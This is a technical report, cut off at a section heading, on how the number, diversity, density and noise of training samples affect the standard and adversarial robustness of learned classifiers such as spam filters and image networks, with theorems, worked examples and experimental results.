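# How diversity and randomness in training data affect the robustness of learned classifiers

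## What diversity, randomness and robustness mean for a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for a text message. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the classification rule from samples labelled with the right answer, so the classifier depends heavily on those samples. Such classifiers often do very well on inputs that resemble their training data and badly on inputs that differ from it, sometimes even when a person would hardly notice the difference. A classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct despite such differences. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and malware detectors, and later found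 it in image recognition, speech recognition and question answering. A large mathematical and experimental literature now covers how far robustness depends on the number and variety of training samples, the patterns in them and the noise they contain.

A learned filter is a trained classifier that screens inputs, such as a spam filter. A guard model is a learned filter that labels conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes this task as a bounded labelling decision, such as whether an input is harmful. In image recognition, "filter" instead means a small array of weights that an image network slides across a picture to detect edges and textures. A less ambiguous name for this array is "convolution kernel".

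### How a filter learns from labelled messages

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a typical learned spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They took about 67,000 text messages labelled "spam" or "benign", set aside 10,000 for testing and trained several classifiers on the rest. The best one used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text.

Training such a filter takes a few steps, repeated many times. The program turns a message into a list of numbers $x$. From $x$ and a large set of adjustable parameters $\theta$ it computes a probability that the message is spam. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ compares this probability with the true label $y$, and is large when the filter gave the right answer a low probability. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over $n$ training samples the aim is

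$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Under this formula, learning any pattern that recurs across samples and helps predict the label will lower the loss, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere.

The BERT filter classified 99.33% of the 10,000 test messages correctly. This is its standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. The filter must have learned patterns that work on messages like these, but we can't tell from its accuracy which patterns it learned.

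In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve this task: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and the object's position. A network using any of them would pass a test on pictures made in the same way, so the test score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the experimenters moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position.

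Position was a shortcut here, meaning a regularity that predicts the label in the training data but fails on other data. Shortcuts in real data are often natural relationships, such as cows usually being photographed on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that simply making a dataset larger does not remove them. Spam filters may also rely on shortcuts. Two of the phone apps that Salman and colleagues tested tended to flag casual messages containing words such as "offer" or "free", though testing an app from the outside reveals only its errors and not the rule behind them.

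Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained filters for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, several of which held only malicious or only benign prompts. In the main experiment, the filter reached an AUC of 0.996 on unseen prompts from familiar datasets. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one; guessing gives 0.5.) When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the prompts contained the information needed for the shortcut "this looks like dataset A, and dataset A is malicious". The gap also appeared in datasets that mixed both classes, so the single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation.

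A pattern in the training data does not always become a shortcut in the trained model, though. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the presence of the word "never" multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which patterns of this kind a trained model uses. They edited a pattern out of a sentence pair, kept the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. By this test, BERT depended on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same data, depended on six.

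### Standard, robust and out-of-distribution accuracy

Standard accuracy concerns inputs as they come. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within a stated limit, so that the classifier errs. The stated limit takes the form of a perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(x)$, which contains every altered version of $x$ that the adversary may use. For images it is often the set of pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$; for text it could be a list of permitted edits. With $f$ for the classifier, Schmidt and colleagues define the two kinds of error as

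$$\text{standard error} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\neq y\big], \qquad \text{robust error} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\exists\, x'\in\mathcal{B}(x): f(x')\neq y\big].$$

An input counts as a robust error if even one permitted change makes the classifier get it wrong. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error, or the share of test inputs classified correctly under every permitted change. When $\mathcal{B}(x)$ includes $x$ itself, as it normally does, robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only if its perturbation set is stated.

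The BERT filter shows how wide the gap can be. It caught 99.0% of the 300 spam messages chosen for the attack tests in their original form, at least 94% under each of three kinds of visible tampering, and 41.3% under one kind of barely visible alteration. Each figure for altered messages comes from a single kind of alteration, so the filter's robust accuracy against an adversary who can choose among them is at most 41.3%. A filter like this is brittle, meaning that it is accurate on familiar inputs but wrong after small or irrelevant changes to them.

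Mathematicians often measure sensitivity to small changes with a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. Suppose a filter computes a score and calls an input spam when the score is above zero. If the constant is 4 and a message scores 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can push the score below zero. The constant has to be read together with the scores, because halving every score also halves the constant but leaves the filter exactly as easy to fool.

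Out-of-distribution accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on test inputs that come from a different source than the training data, with no adversary involved. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relays a distinction between two ways sources can differ. In a diversity shift, the new inputs lie in a region the training data did not cover, as when a new type of scam appears. In a correlation shift, an old regularity weakens or reverses, as when honest shops begin to write "free" in every message.

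Salman and colleagues' filter, which had failed on barely altered messages, caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024. However, the collection contains only scams, so a filter that flagged every message would have caught all 913. The email filter in *AURA*, by Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), did less well on new sources. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed spam and false alarms) was 0.986 on familiar sources, but 0.950 and 0.944 on two unfamiliar collections. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun add that tests on unfamiliar collections are rare in spam research.

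Improving one of these accuracies does not necessarily improve the others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 image classifiers and found that standard accuracy tended to rise with both robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to new image sources, but that the two kinds of robustness had no statistically significant correlation with each other. One recipe with long training and modern optimisation methods raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47, as a fraction of standard accuracy, but lowered robustness to new sources from 0.52 to 0.31. The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models that have similar accuracy on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that among models that had fitted many wrong labels, those with higher in-distribution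 accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Four things that go by the name of diversity

Suppose a developer has 1,000 spam messages, all announcing a lottery prize. She can collect another 9,000 lottery messages, which gives her more samples. She can replace half of the original 1,000 with fake parcel notices and bank alerts, which adds distinct kinds of spam without changing the total. She can choose lottery messages that differ more in length, spelling and tone, which gives the class a wider spread. Or she can add random typing errors to the messages she already has. People describe all four changes as making the data more diverse, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

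Several papers document confusion about what makes a dataset diverse. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data, and the reviewers criticise the habit of treating size as if it were diversity. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) also criticises papers for often leaving their definition of diversity unclear. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) argues that there is no single answer to whether a dataset is diverse, because variety among the people in a dataset and variety among its possible inputs are different goals.

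Here, diversity means the number of distinct kinds, sources or combinations of features in the training data, regardless of the number of samples. Coverage means how well the samples spread over the inputs that can occur. A wider spread within a class improves coverage, and a new kind of message can too. Randomness means variation unrelated to the correct label. In practice, a developer who gathers ten times as many messages will usually pick up new kinds as well, and an experiment that increases both the number of samples and their diversity cannot show which one helped.

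Coverage is also hard to measure, because the result depends on how similar two messages must be to count as a match. Salman and colleagues estimated it by finding the most similar spam message in their own collection for each of the 913 newer scams. Their data covered 93.3% of the newer scams at a similarity threshold of 0.5, but 14.9% at a threshold of 0.8.

### Noise in the inputs, noise in the labels

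Randomness can corrupt a training sample's input values, which *Enabling Smart Data* (2017) calls attribute noise, or its label, which the paper calls class noise. A random typing error in a spam message is attribute noise. Class noise includes a spam message that a tired annotator has marked "benign" and a pair of identical messages with opposite labels.

Input noise and label noise affect training differently. Random changes to the input, with the label left correct, favour a filter that gives the same answer to many versions of a message, and developers often add such changes deliberately. A wrong label trains the filter towards the wrong answer, which a filter with enough parameters can fit by relying on whatever distinguishes the mislabelled message from similar ones. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) considers input noise usually less harmful than label noise. It counts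 adversarial attacks as input noise, but an adversary searches for a damaging change instead of making random ones. A filter may withstand thousands of random changes and still be vulnerable to an adversarial change of the same size.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts such a search into the training procedure itself: it trains the classifier on inputs altered at each step to raise the current model's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

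$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the data and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted changes $\delta$. The inner maximisation is the attack. Starting from a training input, the program takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leads outside it. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered inputs this produces. If the loss were small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack could succeed, but in practice the search finds only some of the bad changes, and success on the training inputs need not carry over to new ones. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network in this way that reached about 87% standard accuracy and 47% robust accuracy.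 The method can also cost standard accuracy. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, adversarially trained image models averaged 0.74 against 0.82 for their ordinary counterparts, while their relative adversarial robustness was 0.52 against 0.12. Nor does the formula promise anything about changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Salman and colleagues used a simpler version for text, in which they altered a batch of spam messages once, added them to the training data and retrained; the filter then resisted similar alterations well and structurally different ones much less.

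### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of study examine how training data affect robustness, and they have different limitations. One kind, the mathematical proof, can establish a result for every possible training method. For example, Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a simple mathematical model of two classes, the number of samples that is enough for good standard accuracy is too small for any learning algorithm to become robust. But a proof covers only data that satisfy its assumptions, and most of the formal work reviewed in *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) relies on very simple artificial data.

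A controlled experiment changes one property of the training data and holds the rest fixed. In one such experiment, Sanyal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then trained networks with different shares of wrong labels. Because they set that share themselves, they could attribute the change in the networks' behaviour to it. It would take another experiment to find out whether the same effect appears in a spam filter, with its own data and a much larger network.

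Comparing existing models lets a study cover many classifiers. Hesse and colleagues could look at 326 because other people had already trained them. But published models differ in several ways at once, such as size, design, training time and data, so any of these may explain a correlation across them. Where pairs of models differ in only one way, comparing them reduces this problem.

Tests of working filters come closest to what users experience. Salman and colleagues sent spam to real telephones and tested three commercial apps. The best app caught 89.6% of the messages chosen for the attack tests when they were unaltered, and 41.2% after barely visible alterations. Nobody outside the company knows what data the app was trained on, so the test shows that the filter is brittle but not whether better training data would have prevented this.

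## Theory: how many training samples robustness requires

Researchers can use mathematical models of data to calculate how many training samples a classifier needs for good standard accuracy and for good robust accuracy, and whether a better training method could close the gap. Schmidt and colleagues analysed two kinds of artificial data and found that robustness requires many more samples for one and almost no extra samples for the other.

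### The Gaussian model

In their Gaussian model, every input is a list of $d$ numbers, called coordinates. One class has the mean $\theta^*$ and the other has the mean $-\theta^*$. Each sample is its class mean plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every coordinate:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad y\in\{-1,+1\},\quad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 coordinates, $d^{1/4}$ is 10, so the noise on any one coordinate can be several times larger than the signal. The classes are still easy to tell apart, because the signal adds up over thousands of coordinates while the noise largely cancels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one labelled sample is enough to learn, with high probability, a classifier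 with a standard error of at most 1%. The classifier checks whether a new input points in roughly the same direction as that sample.

If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the average of the samples, each multiplied by its label, still gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error, but only once the number of samples $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. This holds for $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range, one sample is still enough. With fewer than a smaller constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ samples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. This is at best barely better than always giving the same answer, which has a robust error of one half.

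The two bounds differ only by constants and a factor of $\log d$, so they nearly determine how many samples robustness requires in this model. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a hundredfold increase in the number of coordinates raises that number about tenfold, while one sample is still enough for standard accuracy.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The proof of the lower bound treats $\theta^*$ as unknown, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. From $n$ samples, a learner can form a best estimate $\bar z$ of the class mean, with remaining uncertainty that is equal in all directions. Given these samples, a new input from class $+1$ follows a normal distribution centred on $\bar z$, and a new input from class $-1$ follows a distribution of the same shape centred on $-\bar z$.

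The adversary subtracts $\bar z$ from every input of class $+1$ and adds it to every input of class $-1$. Both classes are then centred on zero, and the learner has no information that separates them, so any rule will be wrong half the time on average.

This attack is allowed if no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The coordinates have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ normal numbers is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times the typical size. For small $\varepsilon$, the attack therefore works when roughly

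$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\sqrt{2\log d}\;\le\;\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\;\lesssim\;\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{2\log d}.$$

In this model $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, which gives the bound above. With few samples, the learner has a slight, mostly correct tendency on each of thousands of coordinates. Together these tendencies give good standard accuracy, but each is small enough for the adversary to cancel. More samples bring the estimated coordinates closer to their true size, which is too large for the adversary to cancel.

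The same shift defeats every algorithm trained on those samples and doesn't depend on the input. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also applies to a change of data source, even when no adversary has studied the classifier.

### A worked example

The following example is this report's own calculation. Let $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, and let every coordinate of $\theta^*$ be 1, so the adversary can change each coordinate by at most a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. The classifier computes $w=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$ and predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

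For a new input, the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive when the answer is correct. It has a normal distribution with mean $\langle w,\theta^*\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$, where $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is the length of $w$. The adversary does the most damage by moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of the matching weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$,

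$$\text{standard error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta^*\rangle}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta^*\rangle-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right).$$

Each coordinate of $w$ is 1 plus leftover noise with some standard deviation $s$. With 10,000 coordinates, the sums stay fairly close to their expected values:

$$\langle w,\theta^*\rangle\approx d,\qquad \lVert w\rVert_2\approx\sqrt{d(1+s^2)},\qquad \lVert w\rVert_1\approx d\left[s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-1/(2s^2)}+1-2\Phi(-1/s)\right].$$

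With one training sample, $s=5$, so $\lVert w\rVert_2\approx510$ and the score has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550. The standard error is $\Phi(-3.92)$, or about 0.004%. The bracket in the last formula equals 4.07, so $\lVert w\rVert_1\approx40{,}690$ and the adversary can lower the score by about 10,172, slightly more than its mean. The robust error is $\Phi(0.07)$, or about 53%, though it varies with the sample drawn and lies between 45% and 60% in about two-thirds of draws.

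With 25 independent samples, averaging reduces the leftover noise to $s=5/\sqrt{25}=1$. The adversary can now lower the mean score by only 2,917, to 7,083. This is ten standard deviations above zero, so the robust error is negligible.

*Twenty-five correlated samples.* Suppose that the noise in any two samples, after multiplication by their labels, has a correlation of $\rho=0.5$ on each coordinate. The variance of the average is then

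$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}=25\times\frac{13}{25}=13,$$

instead of 1. Independent samples would reach a variance of 13 at $n=25/13\approx1.9$, so the 25 samples count as about 1.9 independent ones. With $s=\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$, the adversary can lower the score by 7,467, which leaves a mean of 2,533 against a standard deviation of 1,871. The robust error is $\Phi(-1.35)$, or about 9%.

| Training samples | Leftover noise $s$ | Score the adversary can remove (of 10,000) | Standard deviation of the score | Standard error | Robust error |
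|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,172 | 2,550 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 25, independent | 1 | 2,917 | 707 | negligible | negligible |
| 25, correlation 0.5 | 3.61 | 7,467 | 1,871 | negligible | 9% |

The correlated samples share noise that new inputs lack, so this noise is a shortcut. Collecting more equally correlated samples barely helps, because the effective number of samples, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, cannot exceed $1/\rho=2$. The robust error therefore never falls below about 7%, whereas three independent samples would reduce it to about 0.5%. A developer who looked only at standard accuracy would see no problem in any of these cases.

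### Data for which the gap closes

The second kind of data in Schmidt and colleagues' paper, the Bernoulli model, contains only the values $-1$ and $+1$. Each coordinate agrees with its class pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. When $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one sample is again enough for 1% standard error. If the classifier has to be linear, as in the worked example, robustness again takes many more samples, on the order of $\sqrt d$ up to a log factor for changes of about the size of $\tau$. No linear classifier withstands changes larger than $3\tau$.

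A simple extra step removes the need for additional training samples. Before classifying an input, the program replaces every non-negative coordinate with $+1$ and every negative one with $-1$. An adversary who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't change any signs, so this step restores the original input. A single sample is then enough to keep robust error at or below 1% for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

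Schmidt and colleagues also tested this idea on real images. On MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, a network with a built-in thresholding step needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR10. On SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, consistent with the Gaussian model. The number of training samples needed for robustness thus depends on the kind of data and on whether the classifier can exploit their structure.

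The number of samples needed also depends on the distance between the classes, which overlap in the Gaussian model. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes so far apart that some linear rule withstands every change of size $r$. If the classes are only just that far apart, there are data for which any algorithm has an expected robust error of at least the order of $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, although a standard method reaches an error of order $1/n$ on unchanged inputs. A robust learner has to place the boundary precisely, which requires samples close to it. If the classes have an extra margin $\gamma$ beyond $r$, the robust error falls to the order of $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2 n)$, where $\Delta$ is the width of the whole dataset. This bound does not contain $d$, so a robust classifier can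 be learned from a manageable number of samples even when inputs have very many coordinates.

The extra samples may not need labels. Xiong and colleagues describe two studies in which a classifier trained on a few labelled samples labels the unlabelled ones, and the learner then trains on both sets. This closes the gap in the Gaussian model, though it takes more unlabelled samples than labelled ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that on the order of $\sqrt d$ additional unlabelled samples are enough. Synthetic images can also provide extra samples for adversarial training.

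### Guarantees for every distribution

Two papers from 2026 reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the Gaussian model. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness adds nothing to the number of samples needed in the worst case, apart from constant factors. Their result uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is: the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of labels. Suppose a family with VC dimension $v$ contains a perfectly robust classifier. For any set of permitted changes, a robust error of at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ then takes a number of samples of order

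$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

Ordinary learning needs the same order of samples in the worst case. Montasser (2026) independently obtained the same bound in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with $v$.

The results are compatible because the new guarantee covers even the hardest data, for which standard accuracy alone requires many samples. Linear classifiers on $d$ coordinates have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the guarantee allows on the order of $d$ samples for either standard or robust accuracy. The $\sqrt d$ samples needed for robustness in the Gaussian model are well below that limit. Robustness requires more samples than standard accuracy in that model because the data are unusually easy to classify without an adversary. If a developer's data resemble the Gaussian model, the new theorems don't remove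 the need for those extra samples.

Both proofs also show a weakness of adversarial training, which in its idealised form picks the classifier in the family with the fewest robust errors on the training samples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail however many samples are used, even for some families with a VC dimension of 1. The new methods apply adversarial training many times to random parts of the training data and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each sample with probability one half in each round.

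The vote works because, although each classifier may fail on some altered version of most inputs, different classifiers tend to fail on different versions. In the perfectly robust case, a classifier that saw a sample during training is right on every permitted version of it, so only classifiers that did not see the sample can make errors on it. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that if one leaves out each training sample in turn and tests the vote on it, the majority is wrong for at most $60v$ samples, no matter how many there are.

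The method can require a very large number of classifiers. Montasser proved that some families need $2^{v+1}-1$ rounds of training. With fewer, any algorithm that relies on such rounds has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20% on some data, regardless of the number of samples. Neural networks also rarely allow an exact search for the most robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness in practice. (A separate theorem, the law of robustness, concerns the number of parameters instead of samples.)

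Adversarial robustness requires a classifier to answer correctly under every permitted change to an input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes this requirement to all but a small share of the changes. It proves that, for some families of classifiers, meeting the weaker requirement takes no more samples than ordinary learning, even when the tolerated share is tiny. This is one reason a classifier can learn to withstand random changes from a training set too small to protect it against an adversary.

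### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

The results so far compare how many samples different goals require. A developer with a fixed and perhaps small dataset may instead want to know whether adversarial training is worth using. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can reduce even robust accuracy, which it is meant to improve.

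In their model, the first coordinate of an input is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining coordinates are pure noise. The adversary can move only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, and so can't change its sign. A classifier that used only this sign would be perfectly accurate and robust. But the learner has to find this rule from fewer samples than there are coordinates.

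Ordinary training, continued for long enough, finds the linear rule with the widest margin between the training samples of the two classes. Adversarial training with changes of size $\varepsilon$ does the same after moving each sample towards the boundary, so the first coordinate separates the samples by only $r/2-\varepsilon$ on each side. With few samples and many coordinates, the noise also separates them, because any two noisy samples are far apart. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the learned rule therefore relies less on the first coordinate and more on the noise. This makes the rule harder to fool by changing the first coordinate, but it also errs more often on unaltered inputs.

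For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an adversary of the same strength $\varepsilon$ in training and testing, the robust errors are approximately

$$\text{ordinary training: }\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon)\,r/2}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right),\qquad \text{adversarial training: }\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon)^2}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right).$$

With 1,000 coordinates, 50 samples, $r=12$ and $\varepsilon=4.5$, this gives about 2% for ordinary training and 31% for adversarial training (again this report's own calculation). Clarysse and colleagues proved that the robust error in this setting always rises with the strength of the changes used in training.

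The same pattern appeared in photographs. In one experiment, a network had to tell water birds from land birds while an adversary darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training increased the robust error with fewer than 200 training pictures and reduced it with more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training increased the error with 20 pictures and reduced it with 50. On CIFAR10, where the adversary could cover a two-by-two-pixel square, it again increased the error with small samples and reduced it with large ones. Stopping training early, a common remedy for overfitting, did not prevent the increase.

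The theorem assumes that an attack reduces the information that identifies the object, as all these attacks do. It doesn't cover the more common attack that spreads tiny changes over all pixels, against which adversarial training usually helps. But a spammer who disguises the most telling word in a message is directly reducing the information that identifies it as spam, so developers who have few samples for training a text filter have some reason to compare both training methods before choosing one.

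In this model, enough samples would make up for poor estimates and reveal a rule that is both accurate and robust. In some other settings no such rule exists, and more samples can't remove the conflict between the two goals. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data.

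### The same pictures in a different form

The contrast between the Gaussian and Bernoulli models suggests that the form of the data affects robustness even when the task stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested this with real pictures in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They blurred the edges of the MNIST digits to create more intermediate greys, and saturated CIFAR10 photographs by pushing every pixel value towards its minimum or maximum. People could still recognise the objects. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on pictures altered in the same way.

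| Version of the pictures | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

All versions of a dataset had the same number of samples and showed the same objects. Standard accuracy under ordinary training barely changed between versions, while robust accuracy changed by up to 36 percentage points. Changing the brightness of the CIFAR10 photographs, as different cameras or lighting might, also changed robust accuracy considerably. A robustness figure measured on one version of a dataset may therefore not apply after a change in preprocessing.

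One possible explanation is that saturation leaves the adversary less room to change the image, since a pixel that is already black can't get darker. Ding and colleagues tested this by allowing changes beyond the valid range of pixel values. Robust accuracy stayed almost the same, except on the black-and-white digits, where it fell by two points.

Another explanation is that saturation moves the classes further apart, so that a change of fixed size matters less, but the average distance between classes can't account for the whole effect. Robustness tended to increase with this distance. But when the experimenters rescaled three versions of MNIST to have the same average distance, the share of predictions that survived the attack was still 91.3% for smoothed digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for black-and-white ones.

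On the MNIST versions, robust accuracy stopped rising at about 27,000 training images, while on the CIFAR10 versions it was still rising even with the whole training set. Extra samples may therefore be worth collecting for one dataset and nearly useless for another, even when both are well below perfect robustness.

### Density, dimension and the spread of samples

Xiong and colleagues survey 77 papers on how properties of data affect robustness to adversarial examples. Besides the number of samples and the separation between classes, they discuss dimension, concentration and density, which help to explain these results.

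The *dimension* of an input is the number of coordinates used to describe it. Higher dimension generally makes robustness harder, because an adversary can combine small changes to many coordinates. It also makes adding altered copies of the training samples, a common remedy, less effective, because the number of copies needed grows at least in proportion to the dimension. But the number of coordinates can overstate how much the data can vary. Enlarging a photograph, for example, adds pixels without adding new ways for the object to vary. The survey calls the smallest number of coordinates that could describe the data their *intrinsic dimension*. It reports that when the dimension is much larger than the intrinsic dimension, adversaries have more directions in which they can change an input without changing its meaning.

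*Concentration* limits robustness even with unlimited training data. Every imperfect classifier is wrong on some set of inputs, and an adversary can succeed on any input close enough to that set. In highly concentrated data, almost all inputs are close to the set even when it is small. Ding and colleagues give a similar example for a perfectly accurate classifier. They spread inputs evenly over a ball of radius 1 with as many dimensions as a CIFAR10 picture has values, and divided them equally into ten classes. A change of length 0.09 then defeats the classifier on at least 97% of inputs. Real pictures do not fill a ball evenly, though. Estimates for MNIST and CIFAR10 put the limit well above the robustness that networks had reached, so concentration is probably not the main obstacle there. A later estimate that allowed for ambiguous labels left less room for improvement on CIFAR10.

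*Density* measures how close together the samples in a region lie. Adversarial examples are common where samples are sparse, because the learner has little information about where the boundary should be. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to the dimension of CIFAR10 pictures. The enlarged digits were still denser than the CIFAR10 pictures, and networks trained on them were still more robust. Naseer and colleagues found that density explains differences in robustness between classes better than the number of samples does.

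These findings create a difficulty for anyone who wants diverse training data, because spreading the same number of samples over a wider region lowers their density. Suppose inputs can vary in $k$ independent ways, and a developer spreads $n$ samples evenly over a region of width $R$ in each. The density is $n/R^k$. If she doubles the width, she needs $2^k$ times as many samples to keep the density constant, which is about 1,000 times as many for $k=10$. Xiong and colleagues recommend both diverse data and dense classes, but they note that few studies examine several properties together, and that improving one can worsen another.

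How much this thinning matters depends partly on how the classifier uses its samples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training sample, is directly harmed by wider gaps between samples. The averaging classifier in the worked example uses all samples regardless of distance, and it did far better with 25 samples whose noise was unrelated than with 25 that resembled each other. The theorems do not show where neural networks lie between these two cases.

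It also depends on the inputs the classifier will meet. Samples packed into a small region protect against small changes to familiar inputs but give no information about new kinds of input elsewhere. The same number spread widely covers more kinds of input but leaves larger gaps between samples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' lower bound suggests a way to limit the harm from these gaps. If robustness requires seeing samples close to the boundary, a spam filter's developer with a fixed budget would gain more from borderline messages, such as honest advertisements that resemble scams, than from more examples that any filter would classify correctly.

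## Theory and experiment: what it costs to fit random labels

The theorems on sample size mostly assume that every training label is correct, but real labels are often wrong. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. A large network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, and both experiments and theorems suggest that fitting the wrong ones makes it less robust.

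### Networks can fit pure noise

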